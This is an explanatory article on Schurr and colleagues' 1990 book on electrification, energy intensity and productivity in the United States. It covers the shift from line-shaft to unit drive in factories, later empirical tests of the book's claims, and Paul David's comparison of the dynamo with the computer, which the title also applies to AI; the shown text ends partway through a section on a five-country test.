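# Electricity in the American Economy (Schurr et al., 1990) and the comparison between electrification and AI productivity

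## The book and its explanation of electricity, energy use and productivity

*Electricity in the American Economy* (1990), by Sam Schurr, Calvin Burwell, Warren Devine and Sidney Sonenblum, studies how the spread of electric power in the United States affected production, work and fuel use over the twentieth century. They argue that electricity raised productivity mainly because it let producers use new kinds of equipment and arrange their work differently, and that the gain was large enough that the country as a whole saved energy, even though power stations lose most of the heat in their fuel. Devine's research for the same project later supplied the factory history in Paul David's comparison of the dynamo with the computer, which economists now apply to AI.

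Schurr was deputy director of the Energy Study Center at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American electricity industry's research body, while the team worked on the book. Burwell was a technical consultant in Tennessee, Devine was an engineer at Oak Ridge, also in Tennessee, and Sonenblum was an economic consultant in Los Angeles. Greenwood Press published the 443-page book under EPRI's auspices.

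Eleven of the thirteen chapters are case studies. Two deal with the organisation of factory production (electric motors, then electronic control) and five with the processing of materials such as steel, glass, paper and chemicals. The other four cover coal mining, transport, farming and the home. The remaining two chapters examine long-run national statistics, one on manufacturing productivity and one on energy conservation.

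The authors ask why electricity's share of all energy rose so sharply, how that rise relates to productivity growth, and why the country's overall energy efficiency improved despite the heat lost in generating electricity. According to the publisher's description, the answer to all three questions is technical progress in electrified methods of production and the new ways of organising work that came with them. The supporting figures are in papers the authors wrote in the 1980s and in an older book by Schurr.

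### What the measures mean

A hypothetical workshop produces $100,000 of goods in a year using 5,000 hours of work, $50,000 of buildings and machines, and 2 billion Btu of energy. (A Btu, or British thermal unit, is the heat needed to warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit.) Its labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is $20. Its capital productivity, or output per dollar of buildings, equipment and other capital, is $2. Its energy intensity, or energy used per unit of real output, is 20,000 Btu per dollar.

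Ten years later, the shop makes $150,000 of goods, at unchanged prices, with the same labour hours, $60,000 of capital and 2.4 billion Btu. Labour productivity has risen by 50% and capital productivity by 25%. The shop uses more energy than before, but its energy intensity has fallen by 20%, to 16,000 Btu per dollar of goods.

Any one of these ratios can mislead. In his survey *Energy Use, Technical Progress and Productivity Growth* (1990), the MIT economist Ernst Berndt points out that a firm could raise output per hour almost without limit by buying ever more elaborate robots, and could lose money doing it. Total factor productivity (TFP, also called multifactor productivity) avoids this problem by comparing output with total inputs, each weighted by its share of costs. If labour makes up 70% of the workshop's costs, capital 25% and energy 5%, total input grew by 6%, since hours stayed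 flat and the other two inputs each grew by a fifth. Output grew by 50%, so TFP rose by about 42%.

### A puzzle from 1960

*Historical Perspective*, a chapter of the National Research Council's *Electricity in Economic Growth* (1986), reports that the share of US primary energy used to generate electricity grew from near zero around 1900 to 36% in 1983. Electricity use grew faster than other energy use in every period the chapter covers. Between 1973 and 1983, it grew by 2.0% a year while use of all other energy fell by 1.7% a year.

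Taken alone, the heat lost in generating electricity would have made the country less efficient with energy as it electrified. By Berndt's figures, a power station around 1990 needed roughly 10,000 Btu of fuel to deliver a kilowatt hour, which contains 3,412 Btu, so about two thirds of the heat never reached the customer.

Schurr had met the puzzle thirty years earlier, in *Energy in the American Economy, 1850–1975*, which he wrote with Bruce Netschert for the research organisation Resources for the Future and published in 1960. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used their energy figures up to 1955 and official ones after that, and set them against gross national product (GNP):

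| Year | GNP (billion 1972 dollars) | Energy (quadrillion Btu) | Energy intensity (thousand Btu per 1972 dollar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 79.8 | 4.497 | 56.35 |
| 1920 | 214.3 | 19.768 | 92.24 |
| 1925 | 276.0 | 20.878 | 75.64 |
| 1955 | 657.5 | 39.729 | 60.42 |
| 1980 | 1,480.7 | 76.201 | 51.46 |

Between 1890 and 1920, energy use grew 4.4-fold and GNP only 2.7-fold, so energy intensity, the energy used per unit of GNP, rose by 64%. Over the next 35 years, energy use doubled while GNP tripled, and energy intensity fell by about a third. At the 1920 energy intensity, the economy of 1955 would have needed about 61 quadrillion Btu instead of 40.

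The series measures primary energy, so it includes all the fuel that power stations burned, even the energy lost as waste heat. The fall after 1920 therefore cannot be an accounting effect of moving energy losses from factories to utilities.

The rise in energy intensity before 1920 is less certain. The early figures cover mineral fuels and hydropower but leave out wood, so when a household or a mill switched from wood to coal, its energy use appeared in the statistics for the first time. *The role of energy in economic growth* notes that US energy intensity rises and then falls only if modern commercial fuels alone are counted. When traditional biomass and muscle power are included, the long-run trend is downward. So 1920 was probably less of a turning point than the table suggests, though the later decline still needs explaining. More than half of the decline between 1920 and 1955 had happened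 by 1925, which seems very fast for a change that depended on rebuilding factories.

Energy prices did not force the improvement either. Energy was abundant and mostly getting cheaper, which should have encouraged people to use more of it per dollar of output. Schurr's *Energy efficiency and productive efficiency* (1982) attributes part of the improvement to a shift towards lighter industries and to better conversion of fuel. Jorgenson's *The Role of Energy in Productivity Growth* (1984) reports that power stations became three times as efficient at turning fuel into electricity between 1920 and 1955. Over the same years, electricity use grew more than tenfold, while the use of all other energy doubled.

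Schurr and Netschert also argued that whatever was making labour and capital more productive was making energy more productive too, and the 1990 book builds on this explanation. Schurr (1984), in *Productive efficiency and energy use*, attributed these gains to the quality of electricity and liquid fuels, together with the equipment that used them. Because these raised the efficiency of production as a whole, output grew faster than every input, including energy.

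Manufacturing in the 1920s fits this explanation well. In the indexes that Devine took from the economist John Kendrick, factory output rose by 64% between 1919 and 1929, while hours worked fell by 5% and capital grew by 8%. Capital productivity had fallen over the previous forty years to less than half its 1879 level, but it rose by half during the decade.

From 1920 to the early 1950s, labour productivity rose while energy intensity fell. As the National Academies' *Electricity and Productivity Growth* observes, both would have risen if firms had merely replaced expensive workers with cheap energy, so something else must have been raising output.

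Electricity may not have caused the rise in productivity, or may not have caused it alone. *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, Devine's 1982 memorandum behind the article, discusses another possible cause, the large firms run by salaried managers that the historian Alfred Chandler described, which matured at about the same time. It gives the example of Ford, which cut the time from ore to finished car from 14 days to 3.4 within five years by taking control of its supplies, from mines to railways. Better management of that kind would raise the productivity of labour, capital and energy together, just as electrification is supposed to have done, so national totals cannot be used to separate the two effects.

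The link between falling energy intensity and rising productivity also did not last. According to the National Academies' chapter, TFP kept rising from 1953 to 1969 while energy intensity barely moved. After 1973 energy intensity fell quickly, but productivity growth collapsed, with TFP shrinking by about 0.3% a year between 1979 and 1981. Schurr himself pointed out this break.

### Electricity beyond the motor

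The book covers more than motors, the best-known part of this history. Devine estimates that in the early 1980s, motors that drove machines used over half of the electricity in manufacturing. About a third went into processes such as electric furnaces and electrolysis. Most industrial heat still came from burning fuel directly, and that fuel held roughly 15 times as much energy as the electricity used in those processes. Any further large-scale electrification of industry would have to come from replacing this fuel with electricity.

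Burwell (1985), in *Recent Trends in Industrial Electrification*, examined electricity use in five energy-intensive industries. Between 1974 and 1981, purchases of electricity rose from 0.46 to 0.61 kilowatt hours per kilogram of steel and from 0.43 to 0.46 per kilogram of glass, while the direct use of fuels declined. Part of the increase replaced electricity that firms had generated themselves, since they cut their own generation by 40% over the same period. *The role of electricity in American industry*, an Oak Ridge report, found that energy use per unit of output in industry as a whole fell by 41% between 1960 and 1982, while electricity use per unit rose by almost 10%.

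Coal mining is closer to the factory story. On most big electric excavators, a pair of large motors runs generators that feed several smaller motors, each matched to one function of the machine, which makes most of the shafts and gears unnecessary. *Electricity and technical progress*, a 1987 Oak Ridge study, associates the spread of electric machinery in the mines with rising labour productivity and falling energy use per ton, up to at least 1967. Both trends reversed in the 1970s, which the study attributes partly to government regulation. If regulation can hide the effect of electric machinery, other changes can also exaggerate it when productivity is rising, so the method calls for caution.

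### The Schurr hypothesis and its tests

Berndt named this argument the Schurr hypothesis and stated it more exactly, as the claim that electrification raised both labour productivity and TFP by changing equipment and the organisation of production. The claim about TFP matters more, because electricity could raise output per hour simply by replacing workers, at a cost that cancelled the benefit. For TFP to rise as well, electrified producers had to get more output from all their inputs combined.

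Economists distinguish two kinds of technical progress. Embodied progress comes in new equipment, so a firm gets it only by investing. Disembodied progress is know-how that improves the use of everything a firm already has. The Schurr hypothesis combines the two, since cheap and flexible power led to new machinery, and once each machine had its own motor, managers no longer had to lay out the factory floor around belts and shafts. Berndt adds the role of price regulation, which he thinks had received too little attention. Regulators kept the utilities, which were natural monopolies, from charging monopoly prices, and low prices helped electricity spread.

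Berndt and David Wood tested the idea in 1984 with state-level figures from the manufacturing censuses of 1909, 1914 and 1919. They found that states with more horsepower per unit of capital, and more *electrified* horsepower in particular, had higher labour productivity, both in manufacturing as a whole and in cotton goods. The effect was larger than the extra cost of the equipment could account for. This is good evidence for the idea because it rests on differences between states rather than on one national trend. But the data stop in 1919, just before the great jump in productivity, and states with highly electrified factories may also have had factories that were newer or better run.

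Berndt (1983), in *Electrification, Energy Quality, and Productivity Growth in U.S. Manufacturing*, tried to isolate the contribution of electricity's flexibility to productivity growth in a later period, 1958 to 1977, and found a weaker result. The effect was statistically significant but modest, and it may have peaked by 1958. Of the early findings, this one fits least well with the book's expectation that electrification will keep supporting productivity growth.

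Dale Jorgenson's work often appears alongside Schurr's, but his claim is different. Jorgenson fitted equations to 35 US industries from 1958 onwards and found that technical change in nearly all of them was "energy using". For example, an improvement that lets a factory make the same output with 10% less input overall, but only 4% less energy, counts as energy using because energy use falls by less than the average for all inputs. Energy intensity can therefore fall, as Schurr found, even when technical change is energy using in Jorgenson's sense. Jorgenson's result implies that TFP grows more slowly when energy becomes more expensive relative to other inputs.

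Jorgenson's equations represent technical progress by the passage of time and do not explicitly include the new equipment that is central to Schurr's account. The most common pattern in them was also a stronger bias towards non-electric energy than towards electricity, which gives little reason to think electricity was special. Berndt asked whether the two sets of findings were related at all and left the question open.

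Berndt's adjustment for energy quality bears more directly on the energy-saving claim. A plain count of Btu treats all energy as alike, though Schurr and Netschert had called a kilowatt hour "a pound of coal with a college education". Berndt instead weighted each kind of energy by its price, reasoning that firms pay more for energy that is worth more to them. In US manufacturing from 1965 to 1981, energy intensity in plain Btu fell by 1.96% a year. The average quality of the energy rose by 0.81% a year, mainly because firms were moving towards electricity, and this rise accounted for about 40% of the apparent saving. Adjusted for quality, energy intensity fell by only 1.17% a year.

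This supports the book's idea that a unit of electricity does more than a unit of coal. But it also weakens the book's case, because some of what looks like conservation is firms buying less energy of a more expensive kind. This Btu count also measures electricity as delivered, at 3,412 Btu per kilowatt hour, so unlike Devine's national series, it leaves out the heat lost at the power station.

### The sponsor's interest

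EPRI's members sold electricity, and the research it funded found that using more electricity was good for the economy. Devine's memorandum, sponsored by EPRI and the US Department of Energy, ends with a discussion of what it would take to switch industrial heat from fuels to electricity, which would have greatly enlarged the utilities' market. This is a reason to examine closely which cases the authors chose and how much attention they gave to other explanations, such as Chandler's.

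The book's connection to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) is a poor reason to doubt its numbers, which come largely from government statistics, Kendrick and the 1960 study. Schurr reached the central idea in the late 1950s, well before EPRI existed, and in his own papers he credits liquid fuels and trucks as well as electricity.

However, only a small circle of people had tested the idea. Berndt thanked Schurr for comments on the 1990 survey, and both Berndt and Jorgenson contributed chapters to an EPRI workshop volume that Schurr and Sonenblum edited. Later work from outside that circle is therefore more valuable. Enflo, Kander and Schön (2008), in *Electrification and energy productivity*, studied Swedish industry from 1930 to 1990. They found that electricity raised output per unit of energy in branches that used it for several purposes, even after allowing for the fact that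 energy losses are counted against the power producers. For the United States, *Powering Up Productivity* (2020) used county data from 1890 to 1940 and found lasting gains in labour productivity that also came quickly, which is hard to reconcile with the usual account of a long delay.

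## How electric motors changed the factory

The Schurr hypothesis depends on a claim about how electric motors changed factories. Devine presented the research behind the book's chapter on motors, first in the 1982 memorandum and then more briefly in the 1983 article. He worked mainly from engineering journals and the proceedings of technical societies, and described three ways of getting power to machines. The three methods overlapped for decades, and some firms probably went straight from the oldest to the newest.

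### Line shaft drive

In most factories of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel powered all the machines through a system called line shaft drive. The engine or wheel turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried power from these line shafts to shorter countershafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Other belts ran up through holes in the floors, which could also let fire spread.

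The shafts turned from morning until night, however many machines were working. Devine collected estimates that turning the shafts alone used between one third and three quarters of the engine's power. Workers had to keep the drip oilers full (a large plant had thousands) and shorten the belts as they stretched. If the engine or a main shaft broke, a whole room or sometimes the whole factory stopped.

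At first, electricity changed very little of this. By 1895, the Ponemah textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, was taking power from a hydroelectric plant upriver at Baltic. Its motors stood in the basement near the steam engines they had replaced, and turned the mill's shafts through belts and pulleys. One motor drove 1,200 looms and the other drove 500. The mill now had cheap power from a distance, but power still reached the looms in the same way. This was reasonable at the time, since the firm already owned the shafting and had to change only what drove it.

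### Group drive

In 1891, the mechanical engineer H. C. Spaulding proposed group drive, which divides a factory's machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, was probably the first large example. In 1892, its 43 motors totaled 1,775 horsepower and turned 5,260 feet of shafting, about 120 feet per motor, in perhaps 40 workshops. Workers could stop the motor in an idle workshop while the other workshops kept running.

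Group drive also gave architects more freedom, because the shafts in one workshop no longer had to line up with those in the next. In 1897, the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Middletown, Connecticut, with shops in six wings at right angles to the main building. Driving all six by belt from one main shaft would have been very awkward. Firms could also put related machines in one department and close the belt holes, which lowered many firms' fire insurance premiums.

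The energy savings were moderate. The Morris Safe Company in Massachusetts estimated that its new plant burned 20 to 25% less coal than its old one. Even short shafts wasted a lot of power. In a test that engineers discussed in 1895, seven lathes and a grindstone shared a three-horsepower motor, and turning the shafting took about one horsepower, which was 56% to 88% of all the power used, depending on how many tools were running.

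### Unit drive

With unit drive, each machine has its own motor and the factory needs no shafting. In the 1890s most engineers advised against this except for the largest machines, mainly because it took so much motor capacity. The machines in a group seldom all reach peak load at once, so a shared motor only has to meet their average load plus a margin, while an individual motor has to meet its machine's peak. Equipping the same machines with separate motors often took five to seven times the capacity of one shared motor.

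Electric motors let managers arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials needed less carrying between operations. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses in the same building. With the shafting gone, overhead cranes could run in any part of a plant, rather than almost only on the floors where workers assembled large products. This mattered because, as one speaker told an engineering meeting in 1895, getting a heavy piece into and out of a machine often took longer than cutting it.

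Builders could make factories lighter and cheaper, since the roof no longer had to hold the shafts and pulleys. Lamps and skylights could go where the belts had been, and there was less greasy dust in the air. Motors also kept a steadier speed than belts, which slipped under load. An operator could change speed without leaving the work to shift a belt, and a breakdown stopped only one machine.

Unit drive also let growing firms add machines or whole buildings without rehanging shafts or stopping production. The historian Ethan Kapstein concluded that this was the main reason the Scovill Manufacturing Company of Waterbury, Connecticut, adopted it.

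Devine calls what these gains have in common the "form value" of electricity, meaning the value it has in production because of the form in which it delivers energy, beyond any direct saving in cost. A motor can supply the right amount of power exactly where and only when a machine needs it. Coal and falling water could not do this without an engine or wheel and a great deal of shafting in between.

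### The power bill and the rest of the costs

Fuel or purchased electricity usually made up between 0.5% and 3% of the cost of a factory's product. Devine estimated that the total cost of driving machinery, including equipment and upkeep, was less than a tenth of production cost and "probably closer to one-twentieth". Even a twentieth may be too high, since he estimated the total from a modern finding that energy accounts for about three quarters of the cost of driving machines, and at that ratio an energy share of 3% gives a total of only 4%.

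Suppose a product costs $100 to make: $5 to drive the machines, $45 for other labour and capital, and $50 for materials. Halving the cost of driving the machines saves $2.50, or 2.5% of the total cost.

In 1901, F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. If output rises by 20%, labour and capital cost per unit falls to 1/1.2 of its old level, a drop of about 17%. A 30% rise gives a drop of about 23%. On the $45 of labour and capital in this example, that saves $7.50 to $10.40 per unit, three to four times as much as halving the cost of drive. The $50 materials cost does not change, because each unit still needs the same amount.

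The Printing Office measured the gains in both electricity use and output. With 13 presses running, each impression took 0.553 watt hours when the presses were driven as a group and 0.485 with separate motors, a saving of 12%. With only five presses running, the group drive took more than 0.83 watt hours and separate motors still took 0.485, a saving of over 40%. But the Office's chief electrician, W. H. Tapley, thought these savings trivial beside a 15% rise in the pressroom's output, which he valued at $45,000. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as belts and shafts.

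Wengenroth (1993) similarly concludes in *How They Won the Market* that electric drive could hardly compete on energy costs where steam was already established, so it had to offer something steam could not easily provide. In the early years, people expected this to be a social benefit, the revival of craft shops and small businesses, and thought less about productivity in large factories.

### Why the change took forty years

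Manufacturers first used electric motors to drive machines in about 1883. The horsepower figures in Devine's memorandum show how long the change then took:

| Year | Engines, turbines and water wheels driving machines directly (thousand horsepower) | Electric motors (thousand horsepower) | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 9,378 | 475 | 5% |
| 1909 | 13,981 | 4,582 | 25% |
| 1919 | 13,782 | 15,612 | 53% |
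| 1929 | 9,314 | 33,844 | 78% |

Between 1909 and 1919, electric capacity more than tripled, but direct drive hardly shrank. On balance, manufacturers added motors and kept their old engines. Direct drive did not fall substantially until the 1920s, when it shrank by about a third.

The table probably overstates electricity's share of the actual work, because it measures what the motors could deliver at full load, and unit drive requires a lot of capacity that is rarely all in use at once. It also includes motors that turned line shafts, as at Taftville, so 53% in 1919 does not mean that half of American industry had unit drive.

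Old equipment was one cause of the delay. Few manufacturers wanted to write off engines and shafting that still worked, and utilities found it easier to sell power to firms that were putting up new buildings. One shoe factory in Maine was still turning its line shafts with electric motors in 1962.

The design of the machines was another obstacle. In 1901, toolmakers still generally built machines for belts, and adding a separate motor to some of these brought little improvement. By 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30% of their range for motors, but a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend. Alternating current motors were cheaper and simpler than direct current ones, but they ran badly when their speed was varied. This mattered less as factories moved to specialised machines that needed only a narrow range of speeds.

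Finally, utilities were late to supply cheap power. In 1909, factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57% of it. Alternating current had made it economical to send power over long distances, and steam turbines had made big power stations much cheaper to build and run. Small firms that had rented shaft power along with their floor space could now buy electricity instead. Some utilities also supplied expertise. From 1905, Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation for free, because switching to unit drive did not automatically make firms more productive.

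### Engineers and sellers as witnesses

Nobody collected comprehensive data on which drive systems factories used, so Devine inferred from debates in engineering journals, the design of tools and the growth of utilities that unit drive became the most common form of electric drive only after the First World War.

The memorandum also cites a decline in average motor size, which the article leaves out, but this is weak evidence of a rapid change in the 1920s. The average motor running on utility power shrank from 9.3 horsepower in 1919 to 8.2 in 1929, while the average motor running on a factory's own power grew from 14.3 to 14.5. If ten machines had shared one motor, and separate motors needed six times its capacity in total, the average motor would have shrunk by 40%. The groups of machines sharing a motor may have been small, or fewer factories may have switched than the account implies.

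Drive capacity per unit of capital fits better. It barely changed between 1889 and 1909, fell slightly by 1919, and then rose 36% over the next ten years, as one would expect if firms were giving each machine its own motor. But part of this rise came about because power generation moved from factories to utilities, which reduced manufacturers' capital.

The claims about output deserve more suspicion than the dates. Crocker co-founded Crocker-Wheeler, which made electric motors, and several of the other witnesses worked for it, Westinghouse or General Electric. Factory owners whose new motors had disappointed them had little reason to speak at a meeting of electrical engineers. Devine also uses Crocker's figure to show what unit drive could do, although Crocker referred to "electric driving" in general. And in 1901 only a small minority of factories had electrified, probably those with the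 most to gain. So 20 to 30% is better read as the gain in good cases than at a typical factory.

F. H. Penney of General Electric is a more convincing source. His employer stood to sell far more motor capacity with unit drive, yet in 1926 he still thought it difficult to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all the operating conditions. He thought separate motors predominated in new installations by then, though.

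### Factory records from North Carolina

The original census returns that would have allowed a comparison of individual factories no longer exist. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, instead used reports from North Carolina's labour department to link the records of 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. Over those years, the share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%.

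Damron compared the change in each mill after it electrified with the change in other mills over the same period. This accounts for permanent differences between mills, such as a better site, but not for changes that coincided with electrification, such as the arrival of a more capable manager. Damron found no valid way to separate the effect of electrification from the effects of such changes.

In mills that electrified, output per worker rose by about 10% and TFP by about 9%, relative to mills that did not. (The output figures begin in 1912.) Electrified mills had about 7% more spindles per worker and 12% more horsepower, but since TFP rose almost as much as output per worker, the extra equipment and power explain little of the gain. This is the pattern the Schurr hypothesis predicts, though the gains are a third to a half the size Crocker reported.

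Damron attributes most of the gain to reorganisation, but this is an inference, because the reports do not record how the machines were arranged or driven. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it, while mills that combined electricity with steam or water had no clear advantage. This compares different mills, so it is weaker evidence than the before-and-after results. A fully electric mill could also have been using one large motor to turn its old line shafts.

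Some of the proposed benefits did not appear. Electrified mills were no more likely to run a night shift, and the quality of their goods did not clearly improve. Capital per dollar of output did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The changes in pay fit Devine's account better. The wages of the best-paid men rose by about 4.5% and those of the best-paid women by about 3%, while the lowest wages did not change. This would be expected if better layouts reduced the need for unskilled workers to carry materials. Damron cites a 1934 estimate that this task accounted for over 20% of the average factory's wage bill.

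In other industries, electrified factories produced about 72% more per worker than non-electrified factories in the same industry and year. Allowing for size, capital, horsepower and the share of women employed reduces the gap to 48%. Among 1,140 plants that Damron followed from 1915 to 1920, the gain from electrifying was about 25%. He interprets the smaller gain as a sign that established plants could not get the full benefit without rebuilding. It could equally mean that better factories were more likely to electrify, which would inflate the larger figures. This is less of a concern for the cotton mills, because a mill's earlier productivity did not predict when it would electrify.

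### Reorganisation or cheap power?

*Powering Up Productivity*, by Martin Fiszbein and three other economists, gives a different explanation of the delay. It compares labour productivity in industries that used a lot of power per unit of output in 1890 and those that used little, and tests whether the gap grew faster in counties within 70 kilometres of a large hydroelectric plant. Comparing the gaps cancels out anything that helped a whole county or a whole industry.

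By 1900, being near hydropower had raised labour productivity in an industry that used a lot of power by about 4% relative to one that used little, and by 1920 the difference was about 11%. These figures compare industries a quarter of the way from the top and bottom of the range of power use. The pattern was absent in 1880, before factories had electricity. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries across the whole country, ignoring location, the gain appeared only in 1930. They conclude that the main obstacle was expensive or unavailable power, and that the need to reorganise mattered less.

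Factories near hydropower reorganised quickly. By 1910, power-intensive industries in counties near hydropower were using more capital per worker and had a smaller share of skilled craftsmen and a wider range of occupations. An early example is a mill in Columbia, South Carolina, whose site made it impractical to carry power from the river mechanically. In 1893 its owners accepted General Electric's proposal for group drive with seventeen alternating current motors, although it was the most expensive bid. The mill was running successfully on electricity the following year.

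The effect seems too large to come from electricity alone. Fiszbein and colleagues calculate that in 1920, 1% more electric horsepower per dollar of value added went with 1.5% higher labour productivity. On that basis, an industry that increased its electric power by a tenth would gain more than Damron's cotton mills did from electrifying. Either the comparison includes other advantages of being near hydropower, or it understates the difference in electricity use, which the economists could measure locally only for 1920. Their data also cover only large urban counties.

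Access to a utility mattered even though Devine's figures put power at no more than 3% of production costs, which suggests that its price mattered little. A factory beyond a utility's reach had to build its own generating plant before it could use motors at all, and many small firms could not afford one. Damron found that North Carolina factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electricity, and that beyond this distance being closer made no difference.

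Old equipment also held back adoption. After 1915, the great majority of new cotton mills used electricity from the start. Only 19 of the 136 that opened after 1919 did not. Five of these were in towns with no electrified mill, and three had taken over an existing factory. By 1929, purchased electricity provided 77% of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills, but only 41% in Massachusetts, where the industry was much older.

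## Paul David's comparison of the dynamo and the computer

In the late 1980s, economists took a new interest in the slow electrification of factories because of a puzzle about computers. American firms were buying computers in large numbers, but measured productivity was hardly growing. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this combination of rapid technical advance and slow productivity growth the productivity paradox.

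Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford University, compared computers with electricity in a 1989 working paper, *Computer and Dynamo*, and in a short May 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. (A dynamo is a generator, but David uses the word for electric power technology as a whole.) He argued that factories had taken decades to gain much from electricity, so it was too early to be disappointed with computers.

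David's 1990 article cites Devine's *From Shafts to Wires*. The book by Schurr and his co-authors came out later that year, so David's comparison does not derive from it. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), which David wrote with fellow economic historian Gavin Wright, cites pages 29–30 and 292–93 of the book when describing how electric drive saved capital and reduced the time that factories stood idle.

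David called the dynamo and the computer "general purpose engines". Economists now use the term "general-purpose technology" for one that is used across many industries, keeps improving and prompts further inventions by its users. The definition is loose enough that economists have applied it to the waterwheel, lasers and even the factory system, and David and Wright worried that history may be too short to have included so many revolutions.

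### Why the gains come late

David (2000) restated the argument and answered its critics in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. Part of the argument is arithmetic, since a technology cannot raise national productivity much while few producers use it. At the end of the 1880s, electric motors provided less than 0.5% of the mechanical power in American manufacturing.

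David showed that a cost-saving technology whose share of output follows an S-shaped curve generally adds most to productivity growth slightly after that share passes one half. For example, suppose a new method cuts costs by a fifth and its share rises fastest at the halfway point, by 5 percentage points a year. At that point, the method adds about 1.1% a year to productivity, compared with less than 0.4% when its share was 10% and rising by 1.8 points a year. The effect peaks at a share of about 53%, because average costs have fallen by then and each further saving is proportionally larger. The fast productivity growth of the 1920s coincided with electricity passing the halfway mark in factories.

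This delay would occur even if every adopter got the full benefit on the first day. The actual delay was longer because firms were slow to scrap equipment that still worked, and they made the large savings only after they redesigned their factories around separate motors.

David saw the same thing in offices. In the 1970s, some firms had bought machines built for one task, such as word processing. Personal computers displaced these in the 1980s because they were more flexible, but did little to change how groups worked together. Many firms kept their mainframes and used personal computers as terminals, adding equipment without removing any, much as factories had with group drive.

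Finally, David argues that the statistics miss some gains. Early users of a new technology often use it to provide better products and services, such as electric lamps that were safer than gas or airline bookings at any hour. Statisticians also tended to add new products to their price indexes only after much of the early fall in price, so they understated the growth of real output.

By David's own figures, though, this explains only a small part of the slowdown. US TFP grew by about 1.45% a year between 1929 and 1966 and by 0.04% a year between 1966 and 1989. Even if official figures had understated annual growth by 1.1 percentage points after 1966, and not at all before, some slowdown would remain. The economy's shift towards services whose output is hard to measure accounted for only about 12% of the fall in labour productivity growth. David thought faster turnover of products might explain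 more, but he did not estimate how much.

### The surge of the 1920s

The comparison depends on electricity having eventually led to a large gain in productivity. David and Wright report that TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Manufacturing TFP rose by 76% over that decade, compared with 22% in the private economy as a whole and 14% in farming.

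This result seems to reflect faster growth across manufacturing rather than a boom in a few industries. The economist Arnold Harberger had distinguished growth like yeast, which raises everything together, from growth like mushrooms, which spring up in scattered places for unrelated reasons. Growth in the 1920s resembles yeast, because TFP growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries. In the exception, transport equipment, it failed to accelerate only because it had been so fast in the previous decade.

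Capital productivity followed a similar pattern. The amount of capital per unit of output rose in all seventeen industry groups between 1899 and 1909, and in twelve between 1909 and 1919. In the 1920s, it fell in all but two. Capital productivity also rose more in industries where electricity supplied more of the power, and this relationship became stronger during the decade.

This still does not isolate the effect of the electric motor, since an industry that built many new factories in the 1920s would have got up-to-date management along with electric drive. David and Wright mention Ford's assembly line, mechanical handling of materials and continuous chemical processes, which all spread at about the same time. They treat these as developments that fed into electrification, partly "for the sake of brevity", though they acknowledge that the first two did not strictly need electric power.

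They put more weight on a second cause, the rising price of labour. More than a million immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. The war stopped most of this immigration, and laws passed in the early 1920s restricted it permanently. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to general prices than they had been ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and tried harder to keep their workers.

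David and Wright found that output per hour and output per unit of capital tended to rise together across industries. High wages alone would not explain this, because they lead firms to buy more machines, which raises output per hour even without any new technology but should have lowered output per unit of capital in the industries where output per hour rose most. David and Wright concluded that high wages and electrification reinforced each other. Managers who were already rearranging the machines could reorganise jobs at the same time, and steady, experienced workers were worth more in a plant where one interruption could hold up everyone else.

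### Britain and Japan

If electricity was responsible, other countries should have had a similar surge. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, added Japan to their earlier comparison with Britain. Their figures for annual TFP growth in manufacturing are:

| Country | Before | Fast period | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.2% (1909–19) | 5.3% (1919–29) | just under 2% (1929–37) |
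| Japan | 2.2% (1908–20) | 4.3% (1920–30) | 2.2% (1930–38) |
| Britain | 0.6% (before 1914) | 1.9% (1924–37) | – |

In Britain, too, capital per unit of output fell in every manufacturing group between 1924 and 1937, after rising for more than half a century. This happened even though British industry had lost export markets and suffered from an overvalued pound. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and manufacturing TFP grew faster after 1929 than before. David and Wright thought that countries which electrified later could move quickly because they did not have to repeat the pioneers' mistakes.

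Real wages in manufacturing rose by about 4.5% a year in both Britain and the United States between 1913 and 1924, but productivity accelerated much more in the United States. Expensive labour alone therefore cannot have been enough to cause the American acceleration. David and Wright suggest that American employers had more practice coping with high wages, and that more of their recruits had been to high school. Few had learned a trade there, but they could read and calculate well enough to learn new routines on the job.

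The Japanese evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because an older set of estimates shows manufacturing productivity growing more slowly in the 1920s than in the years before and after. David and Wright preferred the newer figures because they adjust for hours worked and for how intensively firms used their capital, but they also note that the older ones do not fit the history of electrification. Some of the American growth of 5.3% may have been catching up. Growth of 0.2% a year during the 1910s was exceptionally low, and David and Wright suggest the war may have delayed the reorganisation of factories.

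### A test across five countries

Cristiano Ristuccia and Solomos Solomou, economists at Cambridge, at first supported this account. In *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* (2002), they compared the United States, Britain, Japan and Germany and concluded that the spread of electricity could explain faster productivity growth between the wars. Only Germany did not fit, which they attributed to its exceptional circumstances.

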